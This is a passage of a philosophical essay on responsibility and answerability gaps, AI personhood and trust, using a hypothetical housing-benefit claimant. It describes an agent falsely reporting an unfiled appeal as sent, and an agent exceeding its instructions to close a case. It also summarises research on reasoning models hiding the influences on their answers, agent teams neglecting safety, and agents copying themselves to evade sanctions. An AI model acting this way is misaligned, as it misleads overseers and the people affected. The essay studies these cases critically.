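Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), considers everyday robots and narrows the problem to punishment. He thinks compensation is comparatively easy to arrange, for example by making companies pay without proof of fault or setting up insurance funds. But psychological experiments suggest that people also want wrongdoers to suffer in proportion to their guilt, even when they say they care more about deterrence. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. The robot lacks the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment, and its makers will seldom have caused the harm intentionally, recklessly or through gross negligence. Danaher uses "retribution gap" to mean this mismatch between people's desire to punish and the absence of anyone who deserves it.

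A retributivist could answer that nothing has gone wrong, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this, but worries that people's unsatisfied desire to punish will lead them to find scapegoats. His argument is therefore partly a prediction about how the public will react, and it gives no reason to think that anyone guilty has gone unpunished.

### Which gaps affect Ana?

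In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that writers who concentrate on guilt have found only one of four problems. That problem is the culpability gap, in which someone is wronged but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own actions to one another. For instance, a doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. The active responsibility gap arises before anything goes wrong, when the people who design or use a system don't realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

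The culpability gap is probably smallest in Ana's case. Uneven income is a well-known source of error in benefit systems, especially since Robodebt, so a tester who tried only ordinary wages missed something that careful testers look for. Some people are therefore to blame, though each may bear only a small share.

Ana faces the moral accountability gap when the caseworker can't tell her what "criteria not met" means. The public accountability gap fits her case best. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use welfare as an example, citing Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who could not or would not say why their systems for American states had failed. They also describe how automation moves discretion from caseworkers, who meet citizens, to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public hardly sees. The active responsibility gap may have opened a year before Ana applied, when testers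 and caseworkers each left unusual payments to the other.

These problems don't require a machine that learns. Robodebt's division by 26 was entirely predictable, and its victims still struggled to get an explanation.

### Does anything need filling?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. He argues that people hold one another responsible in many different ways, some of which can extend to machines. In his view, people hold an AI system to account if they impose sanctions on it, correct its behaviour and make sure that it improves. But even if he is right about the machine, correcting it helps future applicants and leaves Ana without a reply. Masley's proposal had the same problem.

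Another way to deny the gap is to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may have very little control when they crash, but this doesn't excuse them, because they were sober when they decided to drink and knew they would be driving home. Nobody controlled the lift on the day it stranded the executive, but somebody had decided to install it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reach a compatible conclusion in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that the harm an autonomous machine causes is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators, so no blame is missing in either case. They think the real task is to build machines whose risks are morally acceptable.

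Tracing blame back to an earlier choice works only if the person could have foreseen the danger when they made it. Suppose a driver takes a new medicine that carries no warning, and falls asleep at the wheel. The driver did nothing wrong by taking it. Blame therefore depends on how precisely people must have been able to foresee a harm. If knowing that something might go wrong is enough, everyone who deploys an AI system is to blame for every harm it causes, but hardly anyone is ever to blame for an accident if they must have foreseen the exact event. A reasonable compromise is to ask whether they could have foreseen that *type* of failure, described specifically enough that a careful person would have known what to do about it.

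Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about such gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why anyone should be concerned about them. He argues that the public need not feel cheated of justice, because legal sanctions can satisfy people even when their purposes are purely forward-looking. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that it makes no sense to admit that there is a responsibility gap and then be indifferent to it. The dispute seems to be largely about the word "gap", since Königs could instead say that some harms are nobody's fault.

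Danaher later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that some responsibility gaps are desirable because making tragic choices is a psychological burden, which delegating them to machines can reduce. Delegation is attractive to whoever would otherwise have to choose, but perhaps less so to the people affected by the choice.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist where people use AI, but denies that AI itself causes them, and asks what anyone loses because of them. Gogoshin thinks blame often fails to do what it is supposed to do, which is to encourage responsible behaviour and make wrongdoers repair the harm they have done. People may learn to avoid blame rather than harm, and many wrongdoers are too disadvantaged to make amends.

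Gogoshin cites the philosopher Bruce Waller's example of Toyota, which in its early years fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line. Workers therefore hid small defects until these became large ones. Quality improved once managers started treating reported problems as useful information about the whole process. According to Waller, errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change. For AI, Gogoshin proposes that the people with a legitimate stake in a system should agree to its use in advance, knowing how often it fails, and that everyone should then treat its mistakes as chances to improve it.

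These examples make a good case against blame, at least in organisations that want to learn from errors, but not against answerability. Toyota's reform worked because workers began telling others what had gone wrong, which they had been afraid to do before. A housing department that copied this reform would have to explain refusals like Ana's more readily, including to its own staff.

### Negligence and volunteers

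The most familiar way to fill a gap in blame is to look for negligence in the decision to deploy the system. A city that buys an untested system is at fault even if it couldn't have predicted the particular mistake. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. Society accepts that a bridge can collapse without anyone being to blame, if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of AI if its makers reduce the risk as far as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, since nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers have for bridges.

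Danaher considers the more drastic proposal that releasing any highly autonomous machine is in itself reckless or grossly negligent. He rejects it because people don't judge other useful devices so harshly, and because it would be unfair to makers who could not reasonably have expected the harm. Negligence therefore can't fill the whole gap, but it can fill more of it over time, because once a failure becomes public, it is harder to claim that a similar one was unforeseeable. For example, once one city's system has misread back pay, the next city ought to test for that error.

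Perhaps someone could volunteer to be responsible for the harms that remain. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggested that a sufficiently senior person in the military could accept responsibility in advance for everything an autonomous robot does, even without any other causal connection to it. Kiener (2022) would also have people volunteer, but to take on answerability. According to Gogoshin, they would then owe the victims an explanation and might also have to apologise, check on the victims, and take precautions against similar harm. Only people involved in developing or using the system can take this on, so a company couldn't hire a stranger to do it.

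Kiener's version is easier to accept because people can take on obligations voluntarily, as they do when they make a promise. They don't become guilty by offering to be, and punishing a volunteer would look a lot like scapegoating. The obvious weakness of Kiener's version is that no one may volunteer.

Gogoshin reports that Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that computing professionals have a moral obligation to take responsibility for what their systems do, even though at first sight they are not responsible for it. Goetze calls the tie that creates this obligation moral entanglement. Similarly, a parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but shouldn't react like a passer-by. It is less clear what one programmer among several hundred would have to do, or whether the obligation extends to a city that only bought the system.

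### Answering for an agent's agenda

The person in charge of an AI agent may not see most of what it does. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research group leader whose agent handles dozens of her messages an hour. She would save no time if she approved every message, but if she read only summaries, she might never notice that the agent had been declining one student's requests for supervision week after week.

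She can decide beforehand how the agent should work. Baum and colleagues call her the principal and her instructions a normative agenda. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of what it may do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter over to her. Afterwards she compares what the agent did with the agenda, which may reveal commitments she had never written down, such as making time for students. Then she revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues argue that she fulfils her duty to guard against the harms her role requires her to prevent by doing this conscientiously. If she can't oversee a system in this way, she should postpone using it.

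When a harm of that sort occurs anyway, she must answer for it, whether or not she was at fault. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law. She might justify what happened by showing that the agenda was right to rank urgent commitments above the student's requests, or admit that the agenda was deficient but offer an excuse for not realising it. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The student can demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed the requests.

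David Shoemaker's theory suggests an objection. In his view, people answer for harms that reflect their judgment, and only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. A principal who judged everything correctly and couldn't have seen the danger would then have nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues reply, following Kiener, that she had that opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against that type of harm.

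The reply works even for a danger that nobody had ever thought of if "type of harm" refers to what the principal has to protect, not to how things go wrong. For example, the principal knows that she must keep unpublished manuscripts confidential, even if she can't imagine every way one might leak. Blame depends on whether she could have foreseen the type of failure, but she is answerable as long as the harm was of a type she had a duty to prevent.

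Baum and colleagues limit their analysis to a single human principal and haven't worked out how it would apply to an institution, such as Ana's city, or to several agents that negotiate with one another. They also acknowledge that agendas and inspection records can give the appearance of control without real control.

### One appeal and two failures

Suppose that Ana takes her case to Ruth, a self-employed housing adviser who uses an AI agent to file appeals.

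In the *unfiled appeal*, the agent tells Ruth it has sent Ana's appeal to the tribunal. It hasn't, and the deadline passes. This type of failure was foreseeable because, as Baum and colleagues mention, researchers testing live agents had already found them reporting unfinished tasks as complete. A careful adviser would have asked to see the tribunal's receipt, but Ruth didn't.

In the *closed appeal*, Ruth checks the receipt, and her agenda requires the agent to consult her before it withdraws or settles anything. Three weeks later, the agent tells the tribunal that Ana considers the matter closed, and the tribunal ends the case. The agent had handled hundreds of appeals without doing anything similar. The vendor's thorough tests had never produced such a message, and nobody can find out why the agent sent this one. The failure was foreseeable if described only as an agent exceeding its instructions,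 but Ruth and the vendor had already taken the precautions that this description suggests.

None of the philosophers discusses a case quite like this, so the table extrapolates from their arguments.

| Account | The unfiled appeal | The closed appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Ruth is to blame, because she could have checked | Nobody is responsible |
| Danaher | Ruth may owe compensation, but deserves punishment only if she was grossly negligent | Nobody deserves punishment |
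| Tracing, if the type of failure must be foreseeable | Ruth is to blame for using the agent without a check | Nobody is to blame |
| Gogoshin | Nobody should be blamed; Ruth and the vendor should improve the process | The same |
| Kiener (2022) | Ruth is to blame in the ordinary way | Ruth or the vendor can choose to become answerable |
| Goetze | Ruth is to blame in the ordinary way, and the developers must also take responsibility | The developers must take responsibility |
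| Baum and colleagues | Ruth must answer and is open to blame; the vendor must answer for the false report | Ruth and the vendor must both answer, but neither is to blame |

In both cases, Tigard would add that people can hold the agent to account by correcting it. Königs would ask what is so bad about the "nobody" entries. Sparrow's argument is about killing in war and doesn't easily apply to a missed appeal.

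On most accounts that allow blame at all, Ruth is blameworthy for the unfiled appeal, because her carelessness was ordinary even though the agent's behaviour surprised her. Nobody is blameworthy for the closed appeal on any of these accounts. If nobody deserves blame, strictly speaking none is missing, even if Ana wants someone to be guilty. The gap in blame is therefore limited to harms from an unforeseeable type of failure that occur after everyone has taken reasonable care. A repeat of the same failure wouldn't easily qualify, because the vendor now has to test for messages like this one and warn its customers.

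Ruth and the vendor can still be answerable to Ana even though the agent was unpredictable. Ruth chose to use it on Ana's behalf and the vendor chose to sell it, so each can tell her why they trusted it, what they had done to protect her appeal, and what they will do now. Baum and colleagues argue that answerability isn't divided into shares, so Ruth owes Ana a full answer even if the vendor owes her one too. A contract that lets the vendor refuse to reply would prevent such an answer, as would an office where replying is nobody's job. Ana met both obstacles after she was first refused. For people in her position, the larger gap is in answerability. Institutions could close most of it without making AI more predictable, but not all of it, because Ruth still couldn't give Ana a reason for the message itself.

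## Could the AI system itself be held to account?

Ruth can explain to Ana why she trusted the agent, but not why it told the tribunal that the matter was closed. The agent can at least produce an answer, so perhaps Ana should ask it and let it take the consequences. This seems possible on the view that responsibility is a social fact, since the law already treats companies as answerable for what they do. But being recognised as king never enabled an infant to answer for a decree, so companies must have something that the infant lacked.

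### What companies have

Christian List and Philip Pettit explain what this might be in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose a three-member tribunal has to decide whether the city owes Ana money. The city owes her money only if the lump sum was back pay and she declared it on time.

| | Was it back pay? | Did she declare it on time? | Does the city owe her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
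| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel follows the majority on every question, it contradicts itself by accepting both conditions and rejecting the result. It can avoid this by voting on the two conditions and letting those votes settle the result. It then finds for Ana, although two of its three members think she should lose. List and Pettit conclude that a group organised in this way can hold judgments that most of its members don't share, and that these judgments belong to the group. They think others can hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess the options, and controls which one it takes.

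These conditions don't require a brain, and List applied similar reasoning to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He tentatively accepts that an AI system could qualify as a responsible agent with limited legal personality. He also suggests that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if someone else has taken on the liability. The system that refused Ana would not qualify as a responsible agent, because it only classified applications and could not consider whether a refusal was fair. Ruth's agent comes closer, since a current language model can discuss whether it is fair to close someone's appeal and may decline to close it.

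But a company also has people and property within a court's reach. If a court rules against it, employees carry out the order, shareholders lose money and directors may lose their posts. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson argues that treating companies as legal persons works only to the extent that the people who control them suffer when the company does wrong. Lawyers call a company set up to shield those people a shell company. Bryson writes that an AI system that answered for itself would be "the ultimate shell company".

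Her condition may be too strict. A company can pay a court judgment from its reserves without anyone in charge being much troubled, and the person it harmed still gets the money. If assets matter most, people could give some to a machine.

### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) ask which rights and responsibilities it would be useful to attach to an AI system in a particular setting, rather than what the system really is. They treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community confers and can split up. They borrow the idea from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who point out in their work on property that someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. Similarly, an AI system could face sanctions without having a vote, or make contracts without anyone settling whether it is conscious.

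Existing law already contains some unusual bundles of rights and duties. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm it has caused. This mainly gives injured people something to claim against, since the ship's owners may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, partly to reconcile the country's law with that of the local Māori, who regard the river as an ancestor. The river's status mainly gives people duties to care for it.

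Leibo and colleagues use the ship as a model for the case that worries them most, an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner's death. They consider requiring every AI system to have a human or corporate sponsor, but sponsors die, hide behind anonymous companies, or argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the system would do. A court should therefore be able to proceed against the agent itself, by seizing its money or revoking a registration it needs to do business.

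An agent might evade this by copying itself and returning under another name, much as the owners of an indebted firm sometimes close it and open a new one. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. Each agent could have a permanent identity and money that it would forfeit if it misbehaved. Or agents could operate only within a network of supervisors and peers, who would face milder sanctions if an agent in the network did harm.

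Both designs rely on organisations that people run. Registrars must issue the credentials, and the companies that provide the underlying models must refuse service to agents under sanction. Leibo and colleagues assume that those companies already behave as they should. But ownerless agents are most likely to appear where such organisations are failing, which is also where sanctions would be hardest to enforce.

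Ana's case is different because the city and the vendor are easy to find. For systems with known owners, Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings. The fund capped what the owner could owe from those dealings. Suppose the housing system had its own fund of €100,000 and had wrongly refused 1,000 families €2,000 each. If the fund also capped the vendor's liability, the families would share €100,000 instead of €2 million. A regulator could demand a much larger fund, but the fund's purpose would then be to make the vendor pay, which the law can do without creating a new legal person.

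Bryson raised this sort of objection with Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in *Of, for, and by the People: The Legal Lacuna of Synthetic Persons* (2017). They accept that legislatures could make machines legal persons, since legal personality is a fiction that lawmakers can extend as they choose. But they think people would struggle to hold an "electronic person" to account for violating their rights, and that this problem outweighs any interest that legal personality might protect.

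### Can a penalty matter to a machine?

Bryson's later chapter adds an argument about deterrence. She thinks law exists mainly to dissuade people from doing wrong, and only secondarily to compensate. Prison dissuades people because they dread isolation and the loss of status and of years from a finite life. Engineers can write a program that outputs "Don't put me in jail!", but she thinks they can't give it that dread. She imagines fitting a robot with a bomb that will destroy it if its camera sees nobody for ten minutes. The robot might behave exactly as before, even though an onlooker might suppose that it now fears being alone far more than a person would.

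Leibo and colleagues' argument implies that penalties can work without dread. Drawing on work by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, they argue that an agent with property has something to lose and will avoid acts that would make it lose that property. Bryson allows that a robot able to reason about the bomb might change its plans. So they may disagree less about whether a penalty can influence a machine than about whether it does so reliably. A developer chooses or shapes the goals that lead an agent to avoid fines and can change them, so penalties on the agent would work only as long as the developer wanted them to. The city can't stop its caseworker from minding the loss of a salary, but a vendor could release a version of its agent that does nothing to protect its balance.

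Legislators have mostly sided with Bryson. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. These laws also exclude animals and features of the natural environment, so legislators may have been just as concerned about legal personhood for nature. An Ohio bill from 2025, House Bill 469, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and making people such as their owners and users responsible for any harm the systems cause.

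If a law says only that AI systems can't be legal persons, Ana knows she can't sue the system, but not who has to answer to her. Appointing an AI system to public office doesn't settle that either. In 2025 Albania announced that an AI system would be its minister for public procurement, but the decree made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for creating and operating it.

People can also take AI's power seriously without treating it as a person. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) want to treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, because these systems already screen job applicants and decide on loans. They say explicitly that they are describing what AI does, not attributing personhood to it. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, would probably still be uneasy, since he thinks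 humanising AI makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. A city that called its housing system an "actor" would have to be careful not to use the word as an excuse.

### An agent before the tribunal

Legal status aside, an AI system might be able to do what an accountable person does. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the familiar test of information, discussion and sanction. It begins with Magna Carta, which in 1215 allowed any four of twenty-five elected barons to bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, with force as the sanction if he refused. Kun thinks people affected by AI today are in much the same position as the landowners before 1215, because they have only weak means of questioning or sanctioning it.

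Despite the chapter's title, Kun mostly expects people to answer for AI. The forum questions "a responsible party", such as the developer, about the AI, and its sanctions should lead that party to update the system. Kun also warns that some AI systems misrepresent their identity and actions when questioned, like bots posing as human users on social media. A forum that could question only the AI would have no way to avoid being misled.

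In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) take the idea of an accountable machine more literally and ask what a software agent would need in order to give accounts to others, human or artificial, and to demand accounts from them. It would have to work out what it owes to whom, decide which information to keep, explain its failures and change its behaviour afterwards. They expect such an agent to put more effort into tasks it may have to account for, and imagine one agent sending another a better plan after the two discuss what went wrong. The paper is a research agenda, with ideas for building such agents but no finished one.

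Their survey includes four remedies that people expect when a service fails them: correcting the error, sanctioning whoever was responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that it won't happen again. Suppose the tribunal summons the agent that closed Ana's appeal. The agent can provide its log and answer questions, but it can't reopen the appeal, which only the tribunal can do. Any compensation would come from Ruth or the vendor, and a promise from the agent would not bind the next version of its model. If the tribunal sanctioned the agent by refusing all further messages from it, Ruth would lose a useful tool.

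Accountability between agents may still be useful. If Ruth used several agents, one could question another about a missed deadline and correct its plan before a client suffered. Cranefield and Oren see accountability largely as a means of control and learning, and machines could plausibly achieve both. Ana would benefit from that, but she would still need someone who could give her the remedies.

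### Is the explanation an account?

The best argument that the agent is accountable is that it can explain itself. If the tribunal asked the agent why it had closed the appeal, the agent would probably give a clear and courteous reason, but it would be hard to know whether that reason had anything to do with the message.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In the other cases, the models gave reasons for the answer but left out the hint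 that had changed it.

In the same year Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two results to get 95. When the model was asked how it had done this, its answer described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from texts that people wrote, and to do addition in some other way.

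Companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The experiments still show that an explanation can be fluent and sensible without accurately describing what happened.

People also give explanations that don't match what caused their decisions. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained their choice by pointing to features of the wrong face. If an account had to report mental causes accurately, many human accounts would fail too. Bryson points out that company auditors look for evidence that people followed proper procedures, and never try to explain the employees' synapses. She thinks developers can always provide such evidence for AI by recording how they designed,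 trained and tested it.

A person who gives a reason also commits to it. Suppose the caseworker tells Ana, "I refused you because lump sums count as income." Ana can point out that the rules exempt back pay, and the caseworker must defend the refusal or withdraw it. A supervisor can ask whether the caseworker treats other applicants the same way. If the reason turns out to be invented, the caseworker may be in trouble for lying. When an AI system gives the same reason, nobody is committed to it until the city adopts the explanation as its own.

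The city shouldn't adopt the system's explanation without checking it. If the system misread Ana's back pay, it might still give a plausible reason for refusing her when asked, such as a missing document. The city could defend that reason in good faith while the real error kept affecting other families. So Ana needs two things that a good human explanation often combines: someone has to find out what produced the result, by testing the system as well as asking it, and someone has to answer for the reasons the city gives her.

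### A safety lead among agents

Questions about who is responsible also arise within teams of AI agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why and tried to correct the problem by changing who was responsible for what.

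In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people for $108,000, which averages $1,080 across all 100 patients even before discharge costs. The agents therefore had to choose between letting more patients die and exceeding the cost limit.

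In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager divided it among eight coders, all using the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't consistently have larger gaps. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five.

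Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it if they noticed. Some ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the average gap between single agents and teams fell from 24 points to 4.

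This is good evidence, with some limits. Another Claude model recorded from the transcripts who had tested and fixed what. It had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. For the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic.

Several obvious remedies did not reliably work. Agents reviewed one another's code, in some runs with instructions to look specifically for safety problems. In other runs, every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, or had to report concerns to the manager. None of these measures closed the gap on the sepsis task, and a group chat helped only some of the models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more, though the effect varied across models.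 The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with written safety requirements from the manager. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that a designated leader and clear priorities also helped agents that served different users and shared a budget.

The results resemble Arendt's point about collective guilt. Telling all eight coders that they were responsible had little effect, but giving one of them the task and the power to carry it out changed what the team did. Organisations that use teams of agents have good reason to do the same.

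But the safety lead has only role responsibility in Hart's sense. If a hospital used the program and a patient died of untreated sepsis, the family could not get an apology or compensation from the lead, which may have stopped running when the program was finished. They would need to seek these from whoever set up the team. A developer who had read the study and still ran a team without a safety lead would find it harder to call the failure unforeseeable.

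### Who gets the credit?

People give thanks as well as blame, and Strawson counted gratitude among the reactive attitudes. Anyone who denies that AI systems can deserve blame should therefore be able to say whether they can deserve credit. Mathematicians had to consider this question in 2026, as AI produced increasingly striking results in their field.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, lists as one of the values of mathematics that results have specific authors "who take credit for their discovery and assume responsibility for their correctness". According to The Next Web, it recommends that mathematicians refuse to credit AI systems as authors. Many scientific journals already had such a rule. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has said that chatbots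 should not be authors, because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

An AI company that publishes a proof could sign it in the company's name or list its model as the author.

Readers learn from an author's name on a paper who found the result and who vouches for it. Human authors normally do both, so there was little reason to separate the two roles. Naming an AI model as the author may be the more honest record of who or what found a proof, but readers still won't know who will withdraw the paper if someone finds a mistake. A company can withdraw it, and its reputation suffers if it doesn't. But readers who see only the company's name may not learn how much of the work people did, or whether anyone there understands the argument.

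*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI companies based on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, says that authors are supposed to understand a proof, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. After an important result, they usually travel to give talks and answer colleagues' questions. But AI can now produce arguments that the person who prompted it can't understand, verify or take responsibility for.

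If a proof is written in a formal language, a program can check that each step follows, so readers don't have to take the author's word for it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* points out that translating between the computer's version of a concept and the one people use is still difficult. Somebody still has to vouch that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means.

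András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks his colleagues often confuse fears for their jobs with the aims of their subject. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that the goal should be to expand public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. A theorem is no less true because a machine proved it. Readers could accept his view and still want a person or an institution to vouch for each paper, along with a clear statement in the text of what the AI contributed.

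This would treat credit and blame similarly. A model can produce a proof or a wrongful refusal without being able to take responsibility for either. It would also be awkward for a company to claim its model's discoveries as its own work and then deny responsibility for the model's mistakes.

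## Is it trust if the thing relied on cannot answer?

When her AI agent reported that it had sent Ana's appeal to the tribunal, Ruth believed it and didn't ask for a receipt. She would probably say that she had trusted the agent, just as people say they trust a ladder or a weather forecast. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly, and think that people can rely on a machine but can trust only someone who owes them something. This distinction should matter to policymakers, who have spent years promoting "trustworthy AI".

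### Trust and reliance

The distinction between trust and mere reliance goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, and people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. People can also rely on fear. After someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers may go on buying there because they expect new security guards to frighten the poisoner off. Later philosophers mostly focused on betrayal, and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises them for ignoring the milder possibility of being let down, which fits most dealings with a housing office much better.

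In a 1994 article, Richard Holton kept the connection between trust and betrayal but dropped the requirement of good will. He described a drama class game in which a player closes their eyes and falls, relying on the others to catch them. The player can decide to do this without being sure that the others will catch them. Holton thought this was trust because the player takes what he called the participant stance, which means seeing other people as fit targets of resentment and gratitude. Someone who trusts a person relies on them and is ready to feel betrayed if they fail. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* questions whether trust involves reliance at all, because people can decide to rely on something for practical reasons, and such reasons don't seem to produce trust.

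Katherine Hawley thought that we trust people to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to keep it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to keep it. Where there is no commitment, neither word applies. University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of someone who doesn't rely on their friends to buy them champagne five days a week, though it would be strange to say that this person distrusts them. Commitments can be unspoken, like a best friend's commitment to help in a crisis.

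Suppose the caseworker dislikes Ana, and Ana knows it. The caseworker tells her that someone will read her payslips by Friday, and Ana counts on this. On Baier's account, Ana is at best close to trusting, because there is so little good will for her to rely on. On Hawley's account, she trusts the caseworker, because the caseworker has made a commitment. On Holton's account, she trusts the caseworker if she would resent it when Friday came and nobody had looked, but not if she has given up expecting anything of officials and is only predicting an office routine.

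Hawley's account seems the best one for public offices. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that patients can trust a doctor for being professional without expecting goodwill. Claimants can trust caseworkers in the same way.

### The case against "trustworthy AI"

In April 2019, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines state that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, wrote in a newspaper article that month that the idea of trustworthy AI is "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy.

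Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives the fullest argument for Metzinger's conclusion. The expert group wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself, the people and organisations behind it, and the wider systems in which they use it. Ryan objects only to trusting the technology. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who trusts is confident that another party will do something, thinks it competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it doesn't. People can stand in this relation to AI.
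2. Trust also leaves a person open to betrayal, and not only to disappointment.
3. A party can betray someone only if it could have acted out of good will towards them, or because it owed them something.
4. AI can't act out of good will, because it has no feelings, and it can't be bound by what it owes, because nobody can properly hold it responsible.
5. So people can rely on AI but can't trust it, and calling it trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

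The main alternative to step 2 is what Ryan calls the rational account, on which trusting someone is simply predicting that they will do what we rely on them to do. Ryan replies that this describes reliance rather than trust, and uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, but they wouldn't call him trustworthy. Ryan also draws on O'Neill's observation that people sometimes trust those who have let them down before, as they must for a peace treaty or an amnesty to work. If people can reasonably trust beyond what past behaviour would predict, then trust involves more than predicting from past behaviour.

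Step 2 is still the weakest. Potter's example shows that we don't praise a *person* as trustworthy unless their motives are decent, but not that an engineer who calls a braking system trustworthy is making a mistake about its motives. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt (2021), in *AI vs “AI”*, prefer the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition, which treats trust as roughly someone's estimate, made before they can check, of how likely another agent is to do something that affects them. Machines can easily be trusted in that sense. Ryan can object that this definition leaves out betrayal, but its supporters already know that.

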